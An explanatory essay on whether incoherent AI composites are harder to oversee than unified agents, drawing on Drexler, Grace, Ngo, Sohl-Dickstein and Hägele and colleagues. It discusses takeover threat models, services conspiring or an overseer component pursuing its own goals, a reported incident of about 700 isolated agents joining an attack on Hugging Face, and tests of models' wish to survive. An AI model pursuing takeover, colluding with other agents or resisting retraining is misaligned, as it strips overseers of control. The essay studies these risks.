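# Are incoherent AI composites harder to predict, correct and hold accountable than unified agents?

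## What is an incoherent AI composite, and what would make it hard to oversee?

An AI composite is a system whose behaviour results from the interaction of several models, agents (programs that act on a model's decisions) or services. Each of these components has its own task and its own measure of success. Engineers usually call such systems "compound AI systems". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of ways to tune them, contrasts them with single models and defines them by their multiple interacting components. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) adds that an explicit control logic connects the components. This logic determines which component handles an input, what context that component receives and how intermediate results combine. A chatbot that searches a document store before it answers is a small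 composite. A larger one would be a supply chain in which a separate AI agent places the orders for each company.

A unified agent is a single AI system that chooses its actions to serve one set of goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that work on AI risk had relied too heavily on this model, and that very capable AI could take the form of many services. LessWrong's entry on the proposal, *AI Services CAIS*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

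Drexler argues that dealing with several AI services differs from dealing with one agent, because an outsider can put a question to one service or to its competitor. Describing the services as a single agent, which is always possible, leaves out that choice. Drexler also grants that people could combine services into something that behaves as a unitary agent, so "composite" describes how a system is built and leaves open how coherently it acts. Writers disagree about whether incoherence makes a system safer or more dangerous. Some hold that scattered goals make a catastrophe less likely because nothing in the system pursues one harmful aim with all of the system's capabilities, while others expect erratic harms that nobody can trace.

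### A hospital's ordering system

A hypothetical hospital uses 100 cartons of saline a week and could leave the ordering to an AI composite or a unified agent. In the composite, a forecaster requests stock and loses points for every shortage. A buyer places the orders and gains points for a low price. A storage planner is scored on free space in the storeroom and can block requests. A checker compares invoices with requests and withholds payment when they don't match.

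The storeroom starts with 300 cartons of saline. The forecaster requests 120 a week, slightly more than the wards need. The supplier's discount begins at 480 cartons, so the buyer waits for four weeks of requests before ordering. The shelves are empty after the third week, and the wards have no saline in the fourth. Then 480 cartons arrive, and the planner blocks further requests until fewer than 100 remain, which takes another four weeks. The forecaster has lost points for the shortage and now requests 200 a week, but the buyer still needs three weeks of requests to reach the discount, and the 80 cartons left will last less than one. The checker has also matched an invoice for 480 cartons against a weekly request for 120 and stopped the payment, so the supplier delays the next delivery. The second shortage is therefore longer than the first, and the glut after it will be larger because the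 buyer now has requests for 600 cartons. Three of the components score well throughout, while the forecaster scores badly and its only remedy, asking for more, makes the swings between shortage and glut worse.

In the unified version, one agent does all the ordering and is scored on the total cost of buying and storing saline. The score does not count postponed operations. The agent orders 95 cartons every week, five fewer than the wards need. Existing stock covers the difference for sixty weeks, and after that the wards are five cartons short every week.

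Human supply chains have long had swings like the composite's. In this "bullwhip effect", small changes in what customers buy become large changes in orders further up the chain. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes how the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of such a chain, grew out of Jay Forrester's work on industrial dynamics. John Sterman's experiment with the game showed that players keep ordering because they do not fully count what they have ordered but not yet received. Lee and colleagues later traced the swings to demand forecasting, order batching, rationing and price fluctuations. The hospital's buyer combines two of these causes, since it batches its orders to get a better price.

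AI agents do the same. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) put a large language model (LLM) in each of the game's four seats, from retailer to factory, and ran the game 30 times with identical customer demand. With the small model Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed a great deal, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. They persisted even when demand was held at four units every week. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found the bullwhip in teams of identical LLM agents, though with much less variance than in human teams. Sharing information reduced the bullwhip.

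A small pilot by Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, is the closest match to the hospital's buyer. Four LLM agents each ran one company in a supply chain. The variance of their orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. Much of this came from batching. The agents ordered nothing in up to 60% of decisions and then bought in large lots, although no discount or fixed cost made this worthwhile. The effect does not require language models. A scripted textbook ordering rule amplified the variance about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier, whereas a script that passed on exactly the order it received produced almost no amplification in normal conditions.

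Conflicting goals do not seem essential either. Players of the Beer Game share one aim, the lowest total cost for the whole chain, and the delays and each player's partial view are enough to produce the swings. It is harder to say what scoring each player separately adds. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each seat on that seat's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. When they trained one shared model on the experience of all four seats, average cost fell from 1,585 to 952. The best version of this pooled training still rewarded each agent for its own costs, so the comparison is evidence against training the parts in isolation but does not show the effect of giving them different goals.

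### Three senses of coherence

Someone who calls the hospital's composite incoherent could be making any of three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when its preferences fit one utility function. Such a function gives every outcome a number, and the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its number. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states when this is possible. As *There are no coherence theorems* sets out, the agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

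- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged.
- **Continuity:** if A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C beats B, and some other gamble between them loses to it.

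The clearest form of incoherence is a cycle of preferences. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it holds what it started with and has less money. A composite can have cyclic preferences even when none of its components does. Suppose three components rank three suppliers as ABC, BCA and CAB, and the composite chooses by majority vote. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. More generally, Drexler points out that there is no canonical way to add up utilities across agents, so a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function.

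An agent can fail this test and still avoid a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still has none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Its preferences are then incomplete, so no utility function fits them. It might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. *There are no coherence theorems* describes a policy that prevents this, which is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. An agent that knows in advance which trades are coming can follow the policy without acting against any of its preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also concludes that rational agents need not be expected-utility maximisers. Passing the test proves little either, since a system that never acts passes it, as Drexler notes, and so does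 one that acts only once.

Coherence can also mean that the parts of a system work together and do not undo each other's work. The hospital's composite plainly fails in this sense. Improving the components one by one may not help. *Optimas* (2025), which presents a method for tuning composites, notes that well-optimised components may still work together badly, because an early component may lack information about which inputs suit later ones. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (2025) gives the related reason that people's preferences about the whole system do not break down into separate preferences about each part. Parts can oppose each other without the system failing, though. Drexler considers it a feature when one service proposes and another criticises, and the hospital's checker is there to block bad payments. Opposition becomes a problem when it stops the whole system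 from doing the task it exists to do.

In the remaining sense, a coherent system gives the same result each time it runs the same task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures error-incoherence, the share of a system's error that comes from variance (mistakes that change from run to run) rather than bias (mistakes that recur). By this measure, the hospital's under-ordering agent is perfectly coherent, since it makes the same mistake every week. But so is the hospital's composite as described above, because its components follow fixed rules and, from the same starting stock, would produce the same gluts and shortages in the same weeks.

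Research has tended to run these senses together. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had one group of scientists rank 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. The coherence question had three phrasings: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The intelligence rankings agreed well, but the coherence rankings differed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that the raters had read the question in different ways. The AI company Anthropic, summarising later work by Hägele and colleagues, describes incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior", which combines inconsistency across repeated attempts with a lack of cooperation between parts, although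 the experiments measured only the inconsistency.

### Composites can be coherent, and single models incoherent

The number of parts in a system and its coherence vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| **Several components** | A well-run team: the ordering agents of Long and colleagues after pooled training | A team at odds with itself: the hospital's forecaster, buyer, planner and checker |
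| **One system** | A single-minded agent: the hospital's cost-minimiser, with its 95 cartons a week | A single model that behaves erratically: Anthropic's Sonnet 4, which answered a question about disconnection differently on nearly every try in the tests of Hägele and colleagues |

The two incoherent cases are incoherent in different ways. The hospital's components undo each other's work, while Sonnet 4 gives different answers to the same question. Strictly speaking, only the single-minded system is a unified agent, because a model whose answers vary may not be pursuing any one set of goals.

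A system can also move along a row without gaining or losing a part. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tested groups of LLM agents in a guessing game with no direct communication and very little feedback. With the basic prompt, the agents showed little coordinated alignment. When only the prompts were changed, giving each agent a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement one another.

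### Prediction, correction and accountability

Oversight includes prediction, which means saying in advance what a system will do; correction, which means stopping and repairing it; and accountability, which means settling who answers for the harm it causes. These tasks require different resources, so one may be easy and another hard for the same system.

People predict complex agents largely by working out their goals. This is hard even with one AI agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that no established method attributes goals reliably. Having several agents makes it harder. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) points out that a leading formal measure assumes an agent whose interests do not depend on what other agents decide. The paper gives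 the example of two mice after the same piece of cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. In the hospital example, a manager who knows the unified agent's score can at least guess the direction of its error, but one who knows all four scores in the composite still has to work through the weeks one at a time to find out when the saline will run out.

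Overseers can sometimes correct agents without predicting what they will do. Long and colleagues capped what their untrained agents could spend, which cut average cost by 22% and reduced the spread of costs between runs from 26% to 12% of the average. Nobody needed to know which agent would over-order, or when. A limit of 150 cartons per order would similarly break up the hospital buyer's bulk purchases, but it would not affect the unified agent, whose orders are too small to reach it. Correcting that agent takes a single change to the score, but somebody first has to notice a slow drift in a storeroom that still looks full, which could take a year.

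Accountability relies on records and on people's duties, and a system with excellent records can still be unpredictable. Amar published every decision of every agent, with its stated reasoning, so a reader can see which company ordered what. Yet when Amar repeated one game with the same settings and the same customer demand, the amplification at the supplier went from 8 to 134. Records can also be wrong. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to one model failed, and the software logged each failure as an order of zero and a broken rule, attributing to the agent decisions it had never made.

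The hospital's unified agent has the simplest record of all, 95 cartons a week, but that record does not settle who should answer for an operation postponed in week 61. It could be the manager who chose total cost as the score, or the firm that sold the agent, which did exactly what the score rewarded. If four firms had each supplied one component of the composite, three could show that theirs had met its target, and the fourth could show that its forecasts had erred on the side of caution.

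## Why might scattered goals make a catastrophe less likely?

In the usual scenario for an AI catastrophe, a company gives a very capable system a goal that differs slightly from what people want, and the system pursues it without restraint. Sohl-Dickstein uses the example of a paperclip manufacturer's AI that overthrows governments and covers the Earth with paperclip factories. Such a system would need no ill will towards anyone. Money, energy and political control are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that pursues almost any goal hard enough has a reason to take them.

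That scenario features a unified agent. Some writers think the danger shrinks if advanced AI lacks a single set of goals, and their case amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Taking over or destroying a society requires a long series of actions that support one another.
2. A system keeps up such a series only if stable goals, shared by all its parts, guide it.
3. A composite whose components have conflicting goals has no such shared goals.
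4. Its failures therefore stay local. They may hurt people, but they do not build on one another until they become a catastrophe.

Suppose the forecaster in the hospital's composite could rule out shortages by having the hospital buy up all the saline in the region. The buyer would have to accept rising prices and the planner would have to fill the storeroom, so both would lose points. The checker would stop payment as soon as an invoice didn't match a request, as it did with the first bulk order. Nothing inside the unified agent would block this plan if it lowered the total cost of saline.

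### Bounded tasks, weak goals and hot messes

Drexler starts from the jobs people want AI to do, most of which come to an end. A translation system's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, however much intelligence that takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that any of a wide range of goals would lead an agent to preserve itself and its goals, and to acquire intelligence, technology and resources. Drexler replies that these subgoals are useful only to an agent whose goals extend into the future. In a bounded task they waste time and computing power, so training that penalises waste will tend to remove them, along with abilities the task doesn't need.

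The limits have to cover time and resources as well as subject matter. Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked around 1990 that a system whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess might still turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

Several bounded services could in principle conspire, but Drexler thinks designers can prevent this, at least among systems that answer questions. A conspiracy is harder to sustain when the actors are many and varied, when each makes a single decision without memory of earlier ones or sight of the others' moves, and when one defector can spoil the plan. Designers have reasons besides safety to prefer this arrangement, since competing systems offer better answers and varied critics catch more mistakes. But having many parts does not by itself give a composite these protections. In July 2026, about 700 supposedly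 isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluator METR.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks whether a capable system must have strong goals at all. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) The dangerous kind of goal-directedness is utility maximisation, because a maximiser benefits from anything that gives it leverage. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they become rivals once there is too little energy for both projects. Perfect maximisation is computationally intractable, however, so every real system falls short of it. Grace describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through one that also works the windows, to one near the far end that builds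 a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

Much useful AI might be far less goal-directed than a maximiser. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of if–then rules, such as one that moves it north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to tidy or to improve itself. Buyers may prefer such systems, since a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would cause trouble for its owner long before it threatened the world. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI's goals may also be too short-term to justify a takeover. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess.

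This reasoning applies to single systems as well as composites, because it depends on goals being weak or brief, not on whether they conflict. Grace does not regard it as proof of safety and concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but has seen nothing that makes it overwhelmingly likely.

Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory predicts that the more intelligent a system is, the less coherently it tends to behave. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a strong constraint, and it should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. Language models seem to fit the theory. Sohl-Dickstein observes that when one does something unexpected, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt's wording or the random seed, and hardly ever a rival goal. If the theory holds for far more capable systems, their failures should resemble industrial accidents or misinformation more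 than a war of conquest.

### The evidence for the hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with 14 scientists who had worked in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed the 60 entities, each scientist covering one category. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence; one person did both listing and ranking. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them the hypothesis and shuffled the list for each rater. He asked each rater about only one quality so that nobody could adjust one ranking to suit the other.

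The averaged rankings supported the theory. Raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent within each category: living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. But they rated machine-learning models as far less coherent than living creatures they considered equally intelligent.

These are the opinions of a small group of acquaintances, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. A larger problem is that the coherence question mixed several senses of the word. A simple animal can fit a single utility function well just by doing very little. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and that people may just understand less of what crows do. If so, the survey shows that people find intelligent entities hard to understand, which would not be reassuring if the entity were a powerful AI. The choice of institutions could also distort the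 result, because people asked to name organisations tend to think of successful ones. An organisation that is neither clever nor well coordinated seldom succeeds, so among successful organisations the two qualities could appear to trade off even if they were unrelated in general.

Hägele and colleagues have since measured error-incoherence instead of relying on opinions, but *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this technical quantity differs from what people usually mean by incoherence.

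For composites, the survey may even support the opposite conclusion. Of its entries, organisations most resemble composites, and Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an organisation's internal rules might direct many people toward a more coherent goal than any of them could pursue alone. If so, work on large AI systems might achieve more by helping many models work together than by making each model more powerful. The resulting composites would be coherent, so the scattered-goals argument would no longer apply to them.

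### Harm without a shared plan

A system can be incoherent and still change the world a great deal. One commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that humans sabotage themselves but still control the Earth, so the fate of gorillas depends on humans. Farmers, loggers and miners destroy gorilla habitat without sharing any plan to harm gorillas.

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges the problem and gives a rough formula for it:

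effective capability = total capability × the fraction of it applied coherently

Suppose a human institution has a total capability of 100 and applies 60% of it coherently, for an effective capability of 60. An AI composite with a total capability of 1,000 that applies only 10% coherently has an effective capability of 100, so it outmatches the institution despite being far less coherent. The other 900 units go into actions at cross-purposes, some of which will hurt people. By this formula, incoherence makes a system safer only if coherence falls faster than total capability rises, and Sohl-Dickstein says experiments would have to settle whether it does.

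Total capability has to mean more than intelligence here. Grace remarks that elephants do not rule over gnats, and that a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water. People get most of their power from coordinating with each other and from knowledge that others have stored up. Grace thinks AI systems could well exceed humans at both, but their influence would also depend on whether people let them own property, hold positions or take part in politics. A clever composite that could do none of these things might have much less power than its intelligence suggests.

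Governments and companies offer the best test so far, since both are full of conflicting aims. Governments with feuding ministries have still fought devastating wars. Grace, however, substitutes "corporations" for "AI systems" in the standard argument for AI catastrophe. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and a large one can do things far beyond any individual. Most people nonetheless regard the resulting problems as manageable, so Grace suspects that the original argument proves too much. Companies may be too incoherent to destroy the world, which would support the scattered-goals argument. Or they may be restrained by the people in them, who can refuse an order or report it to the police. In that case, their record is weak evidence about a composite with no people in it. Companies have generally had both features, so we can't tell from their history which has protected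 everyone else.

The kind of catastrophe also matters. For decades, competing manufacturers sold refrigerators and spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. None of them wanted this damage, which accumulated without their actions having to support one another. The claim that a catastrophe requires mutually supporting actions is therefore doubtful for destruction. It is more plausible for a takeover, because people would resist one, and the system would have to recover from setbacks and keep its gains.

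Drexler describes a related effect in the world economy, which accumulates resources and improves its technology even though nobody plans it as a whole. He compares such tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light, and warns against mistaking them for the will of an agent. A composite could drift towards acquiring resources in the same way. Drexler accepts that combinations of services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for research on how to prevent it.

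### Would the goals stay scattered?

Conflict between goals wastes effort and resources, so the people who bear the loss have a reason to remove the conflict. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel. They get less far toward either destination than one driver would. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities might expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next.

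Grace identifies three ways this waste could lead to more coherent AI. A system might revise its own preferences, its designers might revise them, or more coherent competitors might displace it. The hospital would probably take the designers' route, with a manager rewriting the four scores after the second shortage so that running out lowered every component's score. This is a problem for the scattered-goals argument, because the incoherence that would make it harder for a composite to take over the world also makes it worse at ordinary tasks such as ordering saline.

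Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that coherence implies nothing about whether an AI will pursue goals in a worrying way, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground is a perfect maximiser if it wants exactly that series of twitches. Grace replies that a system's internal workings matter as well as its behaviour. Two parked cars might each hold a couple. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. A composite that does nothing because its components block each other is like the second couple, so its inactivity is poor evidence about what it will do once somebody resolves the conflict.

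Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. An agent's attempts to make its preferences coherent can also fail. In the 2022 essay, Grace describes a creature that likes apples more than bananas, bananas as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it values oranges less, to match pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular.

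In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo raises the competitive objection to Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a collection of services that can between them do any task. He argues that if each service is powerful, it is hard to make sure that each is safe, but if each is weak, it is hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo gives several reasons for thinking that weak services would lose to unified agents. Many tasks are hard to divide. For example, Ngo had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas while writing the comments, and it is unclear how separate services would share that work. On simpler tasks, systems trained as a whole had already outperformed systems with human-designed parts. A composite would also need an overseer to choose and combine its services for each new job. The overseer would need broad knowledge of the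 world and long-running plans, and if it had its own goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. The system as a whole might then act on the overseer's goals even if its components were scored on conflicting objectives.

People might also hand over control willingly. Ngo argues that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It could merge its services into one system and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and finds it more relevant than other threats.

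In his report, Drexler argues that a powerful service need not be unsafe, because power and scope are different. A translator, for example, can draw on knowledge of history, law and chemistry and still only translate. Nor would a unified agent have a competitive advantage from avoiding coordination, because it would still have to contain the equivalent of many services and some means of combining them. Putting these in one system hides the complexity without reducing it. Choosing and configuring services are also limited tasks, so no single overseer needs open-ended goals. Drexler expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves. They may have to let AI steer missiles or trade shares because those tasks require speed, but strategy leaves time to think, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can instead give leaders a list of excellent options.

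Developments since 2019 support Ngo on one point. A single general-purpose language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions, whereas Drexler predicted that training for a particular task would exclude abilities that took extra resources and that the task did not need. Engineers still build composites out of such models, and they confine each component with instructions, limited tools and restricted permissions. This limits the component's job, but it is a weaker safeguard than the absence of unneeded abilities that Drexler described, because a component might misuse an ability it has been instructed not to use.

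Even Ngo thinks that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one. The disagreement is about how long such systems would last, because Ngo expects unified agents to overtake them eventually. Ngo therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on unified agents. Working on the larger risk can do more good even if researchers can remove only a small share of it. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 points removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths.

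### Many small accidents or one disaster

If scattered goals replace a rare disaster with frequent accidents, whether this is an improvement depends on expected harm, which is how often something happens multiplied by how bad it is. In a hypothetical example, a composite causes 500 accidents a year that each kill two people. A unified agent causes no accidents but has a small chance each year of a disaster that kills five million.

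| Case | Expected events a year | Deaths per event | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Composite whose accidents all stay local | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Unified agent, disaster chance of 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.0001 | 5,000,000 | 500 |
| Unified agent, disaster chance of 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.001 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |

If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 5,000, the composite and the unified agent are expected to kill the same number of people. At 1 in 10,000, the composite is expected to kill twice as many as the unified agent, while at 1 in 1,000 the unified agent is expected to kill five times as many as the composite. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so people who agree about everything else may still disagree about which system to prefer.

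The comparison depends even more on the claim that a composite's failures stay local. If one accident in a million set off a disaster that killed five million people, the composite's 500 accidents a year would add 2,500 expected deaths, raising its total to 3,500. Such a disaster would happen about once every two thousand years on average, so a long record of minor accidents would be almost no evidence against the risk.

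Expected deaths also don't measure whether a society can recover. A society can survive small accidents and learn from them, and Drexler expects researchers to become familiar with harmful interactions between services because they will see them so often. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Someone who gives extra weight to recovery could reasonably prefer the composite, with 1,000 expected deaths a year, to the unified agent, with 500. But the deaths from accidents would still matter, and accidents become rarer only if somebody can find and fix their causes.

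The scattered-goals argument is about how severe failures would be. It does not show that anyone could predict or correct an incoherent system or hold it accountable, and a system whose failures are mild may still be hard to oversee. Sohl-Dickstein does claim one advantage for oversight, which is that an incoherent system would be visibly incoherent throughout its development, whereas a coherent agent with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people.

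## Are the failures of incoherent systems harder to predict?

Past errors help to predict the next one only if they recur. To find out how far they do, a tester can run the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Error here is the average squared distance between the results and the right answer. Bias is the distance between the average result and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the results and their average.

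Suppose the hospital's wards need 100 cartons of saline, and an ordering agent, run twice, orders 104 and then 108. The squared errors are 16 and 64, which average 40. The average order is 106, so the bias is 6 and bias² is 36. Each order is 2 cartons from that average, so the variance is 4, and 36 + 4 = 40. Another agent orders 94 and then 106. Its average order is 100, so its bias is 0 and its entire mean squared error of 36 is variance.

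Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 4/40, or 0.1, for the agent that always orders too much, and 36/36, or 1, for the agent that orders too little and then too much. Their total errors are similar, but a manager could remove most of the first agent's error by taking six cartons off every order, while no fixed adjustment would reduce the second agent's error.

### Two systems and a hundred tasks

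Suppose two systems each do the same 100 kinds of task once a day. System A always fails on the same five. System B has a 5% chance of failing on each task, independently of the others. Both average five failures a day, but all of A's error is bias. If a failure scores 1 and a success 0, each of B's tasks has an average score of 0.05, which gives a bias² of 0.0025 and a variance of 0.0475, so B's error-incoherence is 0.95.

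One day of tests finds all five tasks that A fails, and an operator can prevent further failures by giving those tasks to a person. A day of tests on B also finds about five failures, but the tasks that failed are no more likely than the others to fail the next day, so giving them to a person would prevent only about one in twenty of B's failures.

B's daily total is much easier to forecast. It averages five failures, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. B has between three and seven failures on about three days in four, and more than ten on only about one day in ninety. This depends on the failures being independent. If B instead had a 5% chance each day of failing at everything and otherwise worked perfectly, it would still average five failures a day, but a forecast of "about five" would be wrong every day.

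System C is a hypothetical version of A that passes all 100 tasks under test conditions but fails five of them in conditions the tests leave out, such as a holiday week when suppliers close. Repeating the tests wouldn't reveal these failures. B would fail at least one task on more than 99% of test days, so testing would quickly show that it makes mistakes.

| System | Which task will fail next? | How many failures a day? | How bad could it get? |
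|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** always fails the same five | One day of tests shows which | Exactly 5 | Depends on those five tasks |
| **B:** 5% chance on every task | Nobody can say | About 5, give or take 2 | Depends on the most dangerous of all 100 tasks |
| **C:** fails only outside the tests | Tests wrongly suggest none | 0 in tests, 5 in a holiday week | Tests give no warning |

"Predictable" can therefore refer to a single act, a total or the worst case, and a system can be predictable in one of these ways but not another. B would be acceptable to an insurer that covers hundreds of hospitals, because the insurer pays for totals, but not to a surgeon who needs to know whether today's order will arrive.

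Success rate, the usual measure of performance, doesn't distinguish A from B, since both succeed 95% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point about accuracy scores in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and borrow separate measures from aviation and nuclear engineering. They also keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. Rare disasters are also hard to find by testing, since a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster on each run has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without one.

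### What kind of errors do language models make?

Hägele and colleagues measured whether language models fail more like A or more like B. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). All were current in the summer of 2025 and can write out their reasoning before answering.

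The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In SWE-bench, each model acted as an agent that had to fix bugs in real software, and small programs called unit tests checked the fixes. A set of safety questions covered topics such as the model's wish to survive and its willingness to accept new training goals.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each set. They also ran all 500 SWE-bench tasks 30 times. Thirty samples gave stable averages over a whole test, but more samples could still turn up rare answers to any one question, so the results are less useful for judging the worst case.

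For multiple-choice questions, their main measure replaces squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

error = D(right answer ‖ average answer) + average D(average answer ‖ single answer)

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The "average answer" is a geometric mean. For each option, the researchers multiply the probabilities from all *n* samples, take the *n*th root, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. A version based on squared distance gave similar results.

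The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions an agent took. Some of the safety questions had no fixed options, so there was no right answer from which to measure bias. For these, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the answers scattered. The scatter also grew with longer reasoning, with a few exceptions.

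Hard questions take longer, so length might only be a sign of difficulty. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question that had longer reasoning than usual with those that had shorter reasoning. Accuracy was similar, but error-incoherence was much higher among the longer attempts. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so more thinking doesn't simply make a model erratic. An operator might still treat an unusually long attempt as a warning that another run could end differently.

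### Larger models and the artificial optimiser

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the researchers call that trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 did not. Larger models were more accurate throughout, and the length of a model's reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than its size did.

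Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test in which they knew the goal exactly. They trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

This describes a bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the bowl 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, so a fixed step size that works well in one direction works badly in another. The models learned from 20,000 example paths of 4,096 steps each. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

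Larger models ended closer to the goal, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If very capable AI develops the same way, its remaining failures will mostly be erratic.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small models missed the target because they lacked ability, which is little evidence about a capable system aiming at a different target. The meaning of "variance" in this test is also a problem. The models always chose their most probable next step, so the same starting point would always lead to the same path. The variance came from differences between starting points, and an engineer could have predicted any path by running the model once from the same starting point beforehand.

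### Averaging many attempts

Unlike bias, variance can be reduced by averaging repeated answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32, a technique called ensembling. For each group size, they compared ten groups with no answers in common. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

Suppose a single answer has a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, for a total error of 0.20 and an error-incoherence of 0.8. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to 0.005 and the total error to 0.045, so error-incoherence drops to about 0.11. Nearly all the remaining error is bias, which further averaging will not remove.

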